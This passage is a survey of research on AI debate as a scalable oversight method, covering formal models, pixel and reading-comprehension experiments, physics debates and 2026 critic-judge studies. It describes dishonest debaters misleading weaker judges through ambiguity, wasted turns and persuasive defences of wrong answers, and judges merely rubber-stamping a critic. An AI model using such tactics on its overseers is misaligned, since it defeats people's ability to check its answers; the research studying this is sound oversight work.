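Alice wrongly wins if only Monday and Tuesday favour her, or only Wednesday and Thursday, and she wrongly loses if only Monday, Wednesday and Friday favour her. If all 32 combinations are equally likely, the judge is right 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the best rule with one speaker and 84% for the best simultaneous debate.

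### What a reply reveals

Suppose Alice quotes Monday's report and Bob replies with Wednesday's. Each side has shown one report, but the judge can also infer that Tuesday's favours Alice, because Bob needed it to win and would have quoted it if he could. Alice now has two reports, Bob has one, and two are unknown, so she is right in three of the four remaining combinations. If Bob instead replies with Thursday's, and the judge knows that he quotes his first favourable day when he cannot win, then Wednesday's report also favours Alice and she is certainly right.

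If Bob replies with Tuesday, the probability that Alice is right falls to 20%. The judge can also learn from Alice's choice of opening, because she would have started with a different report if Bob had no winning answer to that one.

The same report can therefore be a good reply to one argument and a poor one to another, even though all five reports carry equal weight. Glazer and Rubinstein found signs that people argue this way. They told 58 students that an opponent had quoted Tuesday's report, and asked whether Wednesday's or Thursday's would make the better reply. About 69% chose Wednesday. Another 38 students had to answer evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok by citing one city where it had improved. Half chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. A listener may reasonably take silence about Manila as an admission, although choosing Manila looks like a fallacy because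 its location has no bearing on the question. Glazer and Rubinstein say that more experiments would be needed to establish the effect.

To use such inferences, the judge and the debaters must share a rule, and the table above is hard to put into words. Glazer and Rubinstein considered rules for the five cities that mention only whether a city is in the Far East. The best such rule for a debate with a reply requires Bob to answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region. This rule leads to seven mistakes, compared with only four when a single speaker must cite two cities from the same group. Adding an opponent therefore removes one mistake in 32 cases under the best possible rule, but adds three if the rule has to be this simple.

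All the mistakes disappear if Alice can make claims without proving them. She names three days that she says favour her, and Bob wins if he can quote a report that contradicts her on one of them. The judge sees at most one report. This has the same structure as the cross-examination of a circuit.

### A judge who can check one fact

Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) models a single speaker who wants a judge to grant a request. Whether the request should be granted depends on two facts. The speaker can claim anything, and the judge can then check only one of the facts. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a simple rule achieves the fewest mistakes, and that it can be found by linear programming, a standard method of optimising under constraints.

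A judge can benefit from letting the speaker choose the evidence. Suppose a loan applicant has an income score and a savings score, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and deserves the loan if they add up to at least 1. A lender who checks one score at random and approves the loan if that score is at least 1/2 is wrong a quarter of the time. If the applicant chooses which score the lender checks and the cutoff stays at 1/2, the lender is still wrong a quarter of the time, but every mistake is now an undeserved loan. Raising the cutoff to 2/3 reduces the mistakes to one in six. The applicant's choice gives the lender useful information, since the other score is probably lower, but the lender benefits only by raising the cutoff.

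### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, assume a judge who makes no such allowance. Their model, feature debate, generalises the experiment in which debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit. In the model, the world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the correct answer to the question is a number that depends on them. Both debaters know every feature. They each give an answer, then take turns revealing features, one each per round for $N$ rounds, so the judge sees $2N$ features.

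The judge starts with correct beliefs about how likely each possible world is, and updates them correctly on the revealed values, but ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it.

If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, the debate reaches the truth, because an honest debater can reveal all of them alone. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even then, debaters can use their choice among winning arguments to convey information that was not needed for the verdict.

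The result can fail with just $N+1$ features. The error can then reach 1, the maximum, in the worst case, and 1/2 on average for some questions.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if five bolts are all sound. All five are sound, but the judge thinks each is as likely to be faulty as sound, and so initially puts the probability that the bridge is safe at 1/32. In two rounds, Alice reveals that two of the bolts are sound, while Bob, who says the bridge is unsafe, reveals the colour of the paint and the age of the railings. The judge's estimate rises only to 1/8, so Bob wins even though the bridge is safe and the facts he revealed are irrelevant.

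A judge who thought about Bob's choices would do much better. If any bolt had been faulty, Bob would have revealed it and won at once, so his talk about paint suggests that all five are sound. The failure comes from both the judge's reasoning and the limit on what the debaters can show.

On some questions, the judge stays undecided until the last fact is revealed. For example, suppose three people vote at random and the question is whether the number of yes votes is odd. A judge who sees two votes still estimates 1/2, because the third is equally likely to be yes or no. With two rounds, an honest debater can reveal only two of the votes, and the other can spend both turns on irrelevant facts. Both debaters then do best by answering "one half", which is always wrong by 1/2. With three rounds, they would reach the truth. If Alice could state all three votes and Bob could reveal one to expose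 a lie, one revealed vote would be enough to settle the question. Such broader claims commit a debater to something the opponent can later test, and Kovařík and Carey consider them critical for debate to succeed.

A debater can also use up an opponent's turns. Suppose Alice is defending a medical trial, and Bob reveals that the freezer holding the samples broke down. Alice has to use a turn to show that the staff had already moved the samples. If answering one objection takes several facts, Bob uses up several of her turns with one of his own, and the judge may run out of patience before Alice returns to the main question.

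Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting some of these failures by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If this moves the judge's final estimate by 0.6 under optimal play, the worst-case error must be at least 0.3. But an unchanged estimate does little to rule out error. In the bridge example, the judge ends at 1/8 whichever debater goes first.

Many everyday decisions involve weighing separate pieces of evidence for and against. If the pieces are statistically independent, their weights add up when the judge expresses belief as log odds. Each debater then shows their strongest evidence first, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The judge can still favour the wrong debater. Suppose Alice has ten pieces of evidence that each double the odds in her favour, and Bob has two that each multiply the odds in his favour by eight. Starting from even odds, all the evidence together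 favours Alice by 16 to 1. After two rounds, the judge has seen two of her pieces and both of Bob's, and favours Bob by 16 to 1. The odds are even again after the sixth round and favour Alice from the seventh.

More rounds help sooner when a few features matter much more than the rest. In one version of the model, each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature, so the judge might learn that a value is above 1/2 and later that it is above 3/4. Kovařík and Carey assume that the answer varies by at most $L$ across all possible worlds, and that the first feature accounts for at most half of this variation, the second for at most a quarter, and so on. An honest debater can then reveal the most important digits first, and after $N$ rounds the error is at most

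$$\frac{L}{2^{\lfloor\sqrt N\rfloor}}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $L=1$, the error is at most 1/16 after 16 rounds, when the judge has seen only 32 bits. The bridge gets no such guarantee, because any one of its bolts can change the answer completely. Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates are like the first case and which are like the bridge.

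## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Irving and colleagues designed debate for AI systems more capable than their judges, but in 2018 they had few such systems to test. They suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that the debaters know more than the judge even if they reason no better. In this hidden-evidence setting, the judge can learn about this information only through the debate transcript, and the experimenters can score every verdict because they know the right answer.

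### What six pixels can carry

Irving and colleagues ran their digit experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. The judge was a small neural network they had trained on random pixels from these images. An honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing non-black pixels. The judge saw only those pixels and chose whichever of the two digits fitted them better.

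A pixel has one of 784 positions, which takes 9.6 bits to specify, and one of 256 brightness levels, which takes 8 bits. Six pixels therefore carry at most

$$6\,(\log_2 784+8)\approx 106\ \text{bits}$$

The whole image takes 6,272 raw bits, so the judge receives at most 1.7% of them. The judge also ignores the order of the pixels, which lowers the limit to about 96 bits.

Naming one digit out of ten takes only 3.3 bits, so four pixels can easily carry the answer. How much they reveal depends on which four they are. The judge did much better with four pixels chosen by the two players than with six random ones. Irving and colleagues say this is because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie.

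This depends on the liar naming a digit in advance. In another version, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The judge's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. The two named digits give the judge fewer than seven extra bits, but with four pixels they raise accuracy by about 25 percentage points, because a committed liar can't switch to a different lie after seeing the honest player's pixels.

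Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, the dishonest player could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. The honest player could have exposed this lie by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed only non-black pixels. Raising the pixel limit would not have let the honest player show that part of the image was empty.

The players in this experiment were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, using the judge to score them. Their play therefore approximates the best possible play against one fixed judge. The results don't show whether a trained debater would play as well, or whether honesty would also have an advantage in natural-language debates.

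### Arguing about a photograph

In the cat-or-dog game, each player may reveal one pixel of the photograph and can also draw rectangles on it. The judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details until he and Alice disagree about one pixel that he can't explain away, and Alice reveals that pixel.

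People find it hard to invent a detailed lie, so Irving and colleagues usually made their informal games fairer to the liar by limiting how fast the judge could ask for information.

### Stories that the judge could search

Later experiments replaced the image with a story and the pixels with quotations. The main ones use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on this research, Bowman (2023) says that a story takes 20 to 45 minutes to read and that skimming it for a minute isn't enough to answer the questions. The experimenters keep two of the four answers to each question, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

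The first study gave judges limited access to the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters, plus one to three extracts of at most 250 characters each. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question to search the story and decide. At the average reading speed, that is enough time to read about 360 words.

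On the half of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, judges who had only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Also giving judges the extracts raised this to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further (71.7%).

Two arguments with all their extracts could reach 2,500 characters, more than an average reader can get through in 90 seconds. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the result, however, since a pilot group did no better with 120 seconds. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

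Neither writer had seen the other's argument, so the team next hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. With only the story and extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also read the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the pay scheme rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, both groups made fewer mistakes, but the arguments still made no difference.

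### Human debaters with a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Their 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. Judges had no fixed time limit but lost points for each extra round. In 91% of the debates, judges put the probability of each answer close to 50% before reading any arguments.

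Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Quotations covered 3.5% of the average story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies, so judges in consultancies made more mistakes despite seeing more of the story. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time.

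Michael and colleagues also measured how far the judges' probabilities moved towards the correct answer. In debates, the average gain was 0.09 bits per round, or about a quarter of a bit over a whole debate. The debaters wrote about 3,600 characters per debate, the same length as the 600-word debate in the earlier calculation. In consultancies, the gain was only 0.01 bits per round.

It may seem odd that judges who were right 74% of the time gained almost nothing. The reason is that this measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. A judge who always reports 95% confidence and is right 74% of the time scores on average

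$$0.74\log_2 0.95+0.26\log_2 0.05\approx -1.18$$

which is worse than the score of −1 for answering 50% every time. After the penalty for extra rounds, the average judge in a human consultancy would have done better to toss a coin at the start.

The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 supplied little evidence. In debates, it used an average of 127 of the 500 characters available for new quotations in each round, compared with 362 for the human debaters, and about a third of the text it quoted was repeated. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right more often if it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than if it argued for the right one (74%).

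### Model debaters

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, so a transcript had no more than 900 words, or about four minutes of reading. Consultants could write 300 words at a time, so both methods had the same total word limit.

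The debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which could not see the story, picked the one it rated most persuasive. The 21 human judges had passed a training and testing phase. In the final phase, they gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
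| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | About 89% or higher |

The 89% is the accuracy of earlier readers on QuALITY's hard questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all of those readers had answered correctly, so they expect accuracy on their set to be higher.

Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Selecting the most persuasive version helped debaters more when they had the correct answer, and helped consultants more when they had the wrong one. Khan and colleagues think the wrong consultants gained more because the models had learned in training to argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. They also found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so debate may have succeeded partly because the models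 were bad at lying. This objection applies less to debates between skilled people, whose judges still reached 84% accuracy.

Other researchers trained models to win debates instead of selecting among their arguments. Bowman described early experiments at Anthropic in which each side wrote one long argument and another copy of Claude 2 judged them. Training raised the debaters' Elo rating by 100 points, which means a trained debater would beat an untrained one about 64% of the time. The judge's accuracy also rose, although Bowman said the absolute scores were "still not great".

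*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) isolates one effect of debate training by using single-turn debates, in which neither side can respond to the other. The judge reads two separate speeches, as if two consultants had each argued for a different answer. Judges were still more accurate when the speeches came from models trained to win debates than when they came from models trained as consultants. Training against an opponent had changed what the models said, even though the opponent could not reply.

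### What a verified quotation proves

In the debates of Khan and colleagues, a debater marks a piece of text as a quotation, and software checks whether those exact words appear in the story. The judge sees each quotation labelled as verified or unverified. The instructions tell judges to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones. Stronger debaters invented fewer quotations than weaker debaters and used more and longer genuine ones.

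The software checks only the wording of quotations. One question from Parrish and colleagues is about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human captives. Both writers accurately quoted the ship's plea to a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. One writer concluded, correctly, that the ship wanted to deliver its passengers to its masters unharmed. The other argued that such masters were probably bounty hunters.

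The first writer also pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, just as no non-black pixel can prove that part of a digit is empty. A judge who can't read the story has to rely on the opponent to refute the claim if it is false, which would take only one quotation. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why their debaters quoted less per round than their consultants. Consultants have no opponent whose silence could support a claim, so they must supply more evidence.

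Khan and colleagues found that a model judge was less accurate when it saw only arguments, without quotations, because debaters and consultants with the wrong answer could lie more easily. If the judge had no way to verify evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true. The researchers expect useful debates on other subjects to need their own kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

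Khan and colleagues also tried the reverse, letting debaters show quotations without arguments. The model judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, in both debate and consultancy. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read. The result may not hold for human judges, who may be better than a model at resisting misleading prose and might need the arguments to understand why a quotation matters.

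### Longer arguments and more rounds

Allowing longer messages does not necessarily lead to better verdicts, because judges can favour an argument for its length. In a tournament between debaters who wrote about 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, GPT-4-Turbo as judge favoured the longer arguments, even over shorter and more truthful ones. Khan and colleagues therefore asked for 100 words and rejected arguments outside 70 to 150 words. People showed a milder form of this bias in the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues. Every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and each additional extract added 4.2 points.

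Khan and colleagues also ran debates of up to six rounds. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, got significantly worse after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. Both models received the same text, so the weaker one was limited by its own capacity to use it.

Consultancy improved with more rounds, mainly because consultants who argued for wrong answers became less persuasive. An extra round gives the judge another chance to ask for evidence the consultant left out. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply that evidence without being asked, and the judge's questions seem to matter less. Human judges who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than those who only read a finished transcript, and model judges did worse when they could ask questions.

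The human debates run by Michael and colleagues suggest that debates should have a minimum length. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Another 8% ended immediately after the judge switched sides, so nobody could challenge the judge's new reasoning. Requiring one more round could have prevented some of these mistakes, but Michael and colleagues didn't test this.

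The length of QuALITY's stories also limits how long a debate can usefully run. As Bowman points out, debaters who quote from the story in every round will eventually quote all of it, and the judge can then read the story and ignore the debate. At the full allowance of 500 characters per round, this would take about 55 rounds for an average story in the human debates.

### Why the 2022 debates did not help

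The most obvious difference between the null results of 2022 and the later successes is the judge's access to the story. Judges in the first experiments could search it, and they were right about 70% of the time without any arguments. They might have found some of the decisive passages without a debater's help. Judges who can't see the story are right 50% or 60% of the time without arguments, and anything true that a debater reveals is likely to be new to them.

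The researchers also chose different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has extracts from both sides, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposing experts help more than one expert who may be lying (a consultancy). A debate can beat a consultancy even if its arguments add nothing to its quotations, because the second debater supplies quotations for the other side.

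The results agree more than the papers' titles suggest. In 2022, extracts improved people's accuracy but arguments did not. In 2024, the model judge did best with quotations alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also reports that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage. The paper suggests that some of the gains therefore come from finding evidence for the judge rather than from helping the judge check claims.

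A lack of back-and-forth is a weaker explanation, although Parrish and colleagues first suggested it. Rebuttals made no difference in their own experiments. Model judges did well after one or two rounds in the tests by Khan and colleagues, and in the self-play experiments judges were as accurate with one turn as with two.

The participants may also have mattered. The first judges were crowdworkers who earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, while later judges had weeks or months of practice. Michael and colleagues' debaters could adapt their arguments when a judge told them what was still unclear, but the writers in 2022 never heard from the judge during a debate. Parrish and colleagues also found that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were debatable even for people who had read the text. No experiment has varied all these factors separately, so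 their relative importance is unknown.

### How far judges fall short of a reader

Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would have matched the official answers about 92.5% of the time, because the debaters considered some of those answers ambiguous or wrong. Their judges started near 50% and finished at 84%, so debate closed about 80% of the gap between their starting accuracy and that ceiling. The share was about 60% for Khan and colleagues' model judge.

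For human judges, the share of the accuracy gap that debate closed depends on how well people would have done if they had read the story. If they would have answered 89% of the questions correctly, debate closed nearly the whole gap between 60% and 89%. If they would have answered every question correctly, it closed 70% of the gap. An accuracy of 88% corresponds to about 0.47 bits of mutual information with the correct answer, and 92.5% to about 0.62 bits.

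The message limit probably accounts for little of the remaining gap in the human debates. The debaters used 88% of their available characters and 72% of their quotation allowance, and the judges chose to stop when they could have continued. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater had played on a false intuition of the judge's. These categories can overlap, and the percentages come from only about 24 debates.

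Khan and colleagues also found that weak arguments from the honest debater were the most common cause of error, usually because the debater had picked poor quotations. A better debater could fix this without sending more text. But a dishonest debater would presumably improve too, and Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that a stronger system would find.

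A judge who is allowed to abstain can avoid some of these errors. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Confidence was less reliable in the human debates, where judges who reported at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Bowman said that after several months of training and practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

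Some later work still uses QuALITY. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the general ability of debaters and judges on several tasks. It found that results on QuALITY changed with ability much as they did in its main debate experiment, but that ability made little difference on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. More recent studies, including the one by Carro and colleagues, have often not used a hidden source.

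A short story is also a small body of evidence, contained in one document that both debaters have read, and software can instantly check any quotation against it. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a scientific question that draws on a large published literature. They add that a stronger model may rely on knowledge from training that it can't easily cite, in which case it would have nothing comparable to a verified quotation to show the judge.

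## Experiments in which no evidence is hidden from the judge

In an open-evidence setting, the judge can see everything the debaters can but is less expert or less capable. A debater can't win by revealing a passage the judge hasn't seen, so the debate has to help the judge understand or check material the judge already has. The judge's capacity therefore matters more than the message limit, and longer arguments may only give the judge more to check.

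### Ambiguous wording in debates between people

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI had people debate physics questions in front of judges who didn't know the subject. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that they wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

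The first debates consisted of free-form statements of up to 350 characters. They did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a case. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or responded with their own questions. Judges lost track of which objections were still unanswered.

Barnes and colleagues then made each debate narrow to one point, much as in the proofs. In each round, both debaters make an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and each objects to the other's. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the last round. They also found that a debater often can't define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, or about 40 words, and that a dishonest debater can exploit the vagueness.

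Suppose an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. Alice, the dishonest debater, says that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't change. If it means only the ice that remains, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't imply that any water spills. When Bob denies that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant the ice alone. When he denies that water spills, she says she meant the whole object. Bob can try to explain the switch, but he has only 250 characters, and the judge may be unsure what displacement is. Such explanations did not work reliably in practice. The judge can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because Bob has the same character limit as Alice and will be ambiguous too.

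Barnes and colleagues called their remedy cross-examination, although it differs from the protocol of that name in the proofs. A debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what happened later, so it can't tailor its answer to the latest attack. Bob could ask a copy of Alice, taken just after her first argument, whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says no, he attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says yes, he attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes, with the question and the answer limited to 200 characters each.

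In the formal model of debate, adding cross-examination extends what a debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Cross-examination is harder to arrange with people, since nobody can copy a debater. Barnes and colleagues suggested rewinding the debate whenever an answer surprised the questioner, or asking the same question of a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds. They had not tested the version with teammates, and their evidence that cross-examination helped came from several practical examples, not measured success rates. They then ran into the problem of obfuscated arguments, where the honest debater doesn't know which step to ask about.

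### From hidden stories to visible problems

Later experiments replaced the human debaters with models. In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared debate, consultancy and direct question-answering on reading tasks and on mathematics, coding, logic and problems that combine images with text. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on the non-reading tasks than on reading tasks where the judge could not see the story. Carro and colleagues add that without hidden evidence, debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer alone, and could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than, or the same model as, the debaters.

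Carro and colleagues tentatively conclude that debate works best when the gap in ability is moderate. The 2024 work suggested another possible reason for the weak results: models trained to answer questions directly may have had little practice at judging debates.

Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak baseline, because half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. The 2024 experiments therefore included a version in which one debater chose its own answer and the other had to oppose it.

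### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) also lets the second debater choose whether to agree with the first. One copy of a model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. They exchange speeches, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

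The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Software can check the solutions to both, so the experimenters could score every verdict.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy rewards a judge for accepting everything when most solutions are right. For the verdict "correct", the F1 score is

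$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, $FP$ the number of wrong ones it accepts, and $FN$ the number of correct ones it rejects. The verdict "incorrect" gets a score in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is $120/160=0.75$ for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

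In June, the same researchers added three pairings on competition mathematics. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give the scores for all eight, shown here multiplied by 100:

| Debater / judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
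| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 | 62.5 |

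The first three of the five original pairings gained 14 to 16 points over consultancy, and the other two showed no significant gain. The gain on the first code pairing depends partly on how the judge's instructions are worded. With simpler instructions, the consultancy score rose and the gain fell to 7.3 points.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered by 7 to 10 percentage points the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and hardly changed how often it rejected correct ones. Although Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, as a judge it could often tell whether a proposed solution was right, especially once a critic had pointed to a grid that didn't fit.

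### Two conditions for a gain

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that debate helps when the critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than a judge who reads only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims, not just summarise them.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. With the smaller Qwen models, the critic was less than one point better than the judge, and with gpt-oss it was slightly worse. To measure checking, the researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. The successful judges did so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it had more text to read.

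Since the conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The June results also cast doubt on how well the successful judges were checking. The judge Qwen3.5-35B had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, which may explain part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues think much of debate's success probably comes from the critic's superior judgement, with the judge "just rubber stamping" it. The judge and the critic also came from the same family of models in every pairing, so they may miss the same errors.

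If judges mostly copy the critic, their verdicts can be no better than the critic's, and the critic's "agree" or "disagree" may account for much of the whole transcript's effect on the verdict. Copying is safe only when the critic is trying to be accurate. In a comment on the June post, a researcher from earlier debate experiments objected that such a critic makes the method a more elaborate grader, and that oversight research needs to test opponents who try to win.

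The same commenter pointed out a flaw in macro-F1. A judge that guesses at random scores higher if it says "correct" about half the time than nine times in ten, so debate could seem to improve a judge just by making it say "correct" less often. Elasky and colleagues accepted the point, but calculated that on the first code pairing this effect would account for about one point of the 14-point gain. Plain accuracy also rose in the successful pairings, by about 11 points on the puzzles, 8 on code and 2.5 to 5 on mathematics.

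### Extra speeches that changed nothing

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the successful judges, who gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether they read a full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. In these experiments, one independent critique provided almost all of debate's benefit with less text and computation. The finding covers only verdicts from models not trained to debate, and rebuttals might still be useful in training.

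In consultancy on mathematics, all three judges scored 7 to 11 points lower when they also read the proposer's defence than when they read the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues found from the transcripts that the defence of a wrong solution often persuaded weaker judges to accept it. For gpt-oss, debate scored 6 points higher than consultancy but no higher than the solution alone, so the critic only undid the harm caused by the defence. Without the solution-only baseline, this result would have looked like a success for debate.

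### Human judges and mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. In five experiments, 507 participants read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. There were ten topics, and each participant read about one. About half started with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who falsely believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also think that US policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Participants chose between two specific statements like these, read a debate about them and chose again.

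The increase from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant. People who questioned a single consultant became more confident, but their scores did not change meaningfully (51.3% to 48.8%).

The final accuracy of 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the final figure runs from about 47% to 67%, so this group alone doesn't show that readers of a debate do better than guessing. If errors are spread evenly over the two answers, a verdict at 57.6% accuracy provides less than 0.02 bits of information about the right answer, compared with about 0.47 bits at the 88% accuracy that human judges reached on hidden stories.

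The low starting figure may also exaggerate the gain. The other four groups began between 50% and 52%, so the 41.3% may be partly bad luck, and a group that was only guessing would tend to move back towards 50%. Two other groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with anyone. One rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%. If the group sizes are inferred from the percentages, the three groups together had about 324 people, and their accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This is better evidence that the debates helped, but the effect is about ten percentage points.

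Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. A separate group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another statement on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% beforehand, but neither this increase nor the difference from chance was significant. This accuracy was almost the same as after an ordinary debate, which Carro and colleagues read as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points either way, so the data are also consistent with the benefit being lost.

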